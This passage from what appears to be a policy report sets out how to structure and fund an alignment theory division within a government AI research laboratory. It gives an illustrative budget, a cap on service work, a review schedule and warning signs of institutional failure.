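| Separate nonprofit on a block contract | Absorption into urgent tasks; federal pay limits | Dependence on one customer; distance from experiments |
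| Outside theorists on retainer | Shared mistakes inside the programme | Shallow work, because nobody has enough time |
| Dispersed grants | Betting everything on one wrong idea | Scattered results that nobody has the job of combining |

The case for grants is stronger than this history might suggest. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that most of the relevant experts work in universities, start-ups and AI companies, so the government should fund them there. The National Science Foundation could do this quickly through two existing fast-grant programmes, without a new law. In an earlier programme of the same kind, more than 10% of projects were tied to transformative results. Kraprayoon also proposes a fellowship for young researchers, some of whom would serve fixed terms running the grants. The fellowship would cost about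 $40 million a year including the grants, or $5 million to $10 million for a pilot.

Companies would join a consortium and contribute computing time and access to their models, which would address the worst weakness of grants. But they might not contribute their newest models, and the plan focuses mainly on testing, hardware security and the behaviour of AI agents. A theorist with an idea that takes five years to develop would probably need several grants in a row.

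The choice between a division and a nonprofit is closer. A division hears about problems first, and its leader can argue with the programme's head in person. A nonprofit can pay more and refuse requests more easily, but its contract doesn't guarantee independence, because the sponsor may still supervise it closely. In 2013, critics of the Department of Energy complained that officials were approving in advance, and then double-checking, decisions that research teams and laboratory managers should have made.

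If a contractor runs the whole programme, as the University of California ran Los Alamos, the theorists can form a division inside it without being subject to civil service pay. They would still need a cap on service work, which is the main danger of a division. This is probably the best choice for a new programme that needs many experimenters as well as theorists. If the programme has to be an ordinary federal office, a separate nonprofit for the theorists looks better.

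Either one should have some consultants and a small grant fund, because people outside are more likely to notice a mistake that everyone inside shares. The fund needs its own staff, or the theorists will spend their time reading applications, as the British alignment team did.

### A worked example

Suppose a contractor runs an alignment laboratory with 2,000 staff and a budget of $2 billion a year for the Department of Energy. The laboratory opens on 1 October 2027 under a five-year contract, and its theory division will have 60 people. All the figures in this example, including the salaries and computing prices, are illustrative.

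| Part of the division | People | Average salary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five theory groups of seven | 35 | $350,000 | $12.25 million |
| Theorists with no assigned tasks | 3 | $350,000 | $1.05 million |
| Engineers for computing and proof checking | 12 | $300,000 | $3.60 million |
| Experimenters on one-year exchanges | 4 | $300,000 | $1.20 million |
| Division leader | 1 | $400,000 | $0.40 million |
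| Administrators | 5 | $140,000 | $0.70 million |
| Whole division | 60 | $320,000 | $19.20 million |

The three theorists without assigned tasks are there to notice neglected questions, as Niels Bohr did at Los Alamos. If all 35 theorists in the groups had to keep up with one another, they would form 595 pairs. Dividing them into five groups of seven, with only the leaders talking across groups, cuts this to 115. The three unassigned theorists can also pass along ideas that the leaders fail to carry between groups.

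Benefits and overheads add 40% to salaries, bringing staff costs to $26.9 million. Computing takes another $30 million, and consultants, visitors and travel take $3.1 million. The total of $60 million is 3% of the laboratory's budget, and the division also has 3% of the laboratory's people. At $3 an hour for each chip, the computing money would run about 1,140 chips all year. The division should hold its computing allocation in chip-hours, so that a rise in prices doesn't reduce it.

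If the laboratory capped its 38 theorists' salaries at $228,000, the civil service limit for senior scientific posts, it would save $4.6 million a year, or about 0.2% of its budget. Losing one good group would probably cost it more.

The division opens with 30 people and grows by 30% a year, the rate in Vyssotsky's rule of thumb, so it reaches 60 by mid-2030. Until then, it should be able to keep unspent money as a reserve, if the contract allows.

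Service work may take up to 20% of the 35 theorists' time, the equivalent of seven full-time people. If each theorist works 46 weeks a year, the cap comes to 322 person-weeks, or 1,610 days. That is an average of less than one day a year for each of the other 1,940 people in the laboratory. The five groups could take turns handling requests for about nine weeks each, leaving the other four free for their own work. The group on duty could swap a request with another group that knows the subject better.

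When requests exceed the cap, the laboratory's director decides which to drop. The director may suspend the cap for 30 days in an emergency, but only in writing, and the theorists get the time back later in the year. At the Department of Energy's laboratories, the contract itself is the sponsoring agreement, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federally funded research and development centers*, so the founder could write the cap and the 3% share into it.

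The division has three main reviews:

| Date | What the reviewers look at | What they may recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2029 | Service hours, access to information, computing and vacancies, but not results | Changes in how the laboratory treats the division |
| 1 October 2030 | The research itself, with reviewers from outside the laboratory | Closing or starting individual groups |
| 1 April 2031 | The whole division, as part of the decision on the laboratory's contract | Renewal, changes or an orderly end |

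The last date is 18 months before the contract ends, because a competition for a new contractor could take that long. By then the division will have been at full size for less than a year, so the reviewers should look for signs of progress rather than a solution: clearer definitions, good explanations of failed ideas, and experiments run because of the theorists' work.

### Signs that protection is failing

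The division's leader can watch for most of these problems by keeping a few simple records. The thresholds below are suggestions for a division of 60 people.

The clearest warning sign is service work above 20% for two quarters in a row. The first step is to find out who is requesting it. If most requests come from one team, that team should hire its own applied theorist, much as Bell Labs set up a separate group to help people use the transistor. If they come from across the programme, the director has stopped enforcing the cap, and the leader should take the figures to the sponsor.

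Theorists may also drift into short-term work while keeping to the cap. If the share of projects due to finish within a year rises from a third to two-thirds, they are probably choosing problems that look good at a review. Holding reviews less often may help, as may giving a raise to someone whose long project failed for interesting reasons.

If four of the 38 theorists left in a year, that might be chance, but two group leaders leaving within six months is more serious. Somebody from outside the laboratory should ask the leaders why they left. Better pay will help if the reason was money, but not if managers kept changing the problems they worked on. A whole team can leave for a better offer, as the British one did, so each group should have a second person who could lead it and notes good enough for a newcomer to continue the work.

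If nobody outside the division has used any of a group's results after two years, the group may be working on the wrong thing. Its results may also be too early to use, or neighbouring teams may not understand them. The programme can find out which by sending a theorist to sit with an experimental team for three months, which takes little staff time. If that changes nothing, the reviewers can decide whether to close the group, and should let its members join other groups.

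Delays are easy to miss because theorists tend to work around them. If permission to study a model that experimenters already use takes more than a month, the director should have to approve or refuse the request personally. The director should also have to rule personally when other divisions keep borrowing the theorists' computing hours, or when small purchases need more signatures every year.

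Apparent contentment throughout the division may be the most worrying sign. If a division studies a hard problem for two years and never reports an obstacle, either it has been very lucky or its members have learned to tell managers what they like to hear. The leader should ask the consultants to look for flaws in the division's most reassuring result, pay them the same whatever they find, and send their report to the sponsor unedited.
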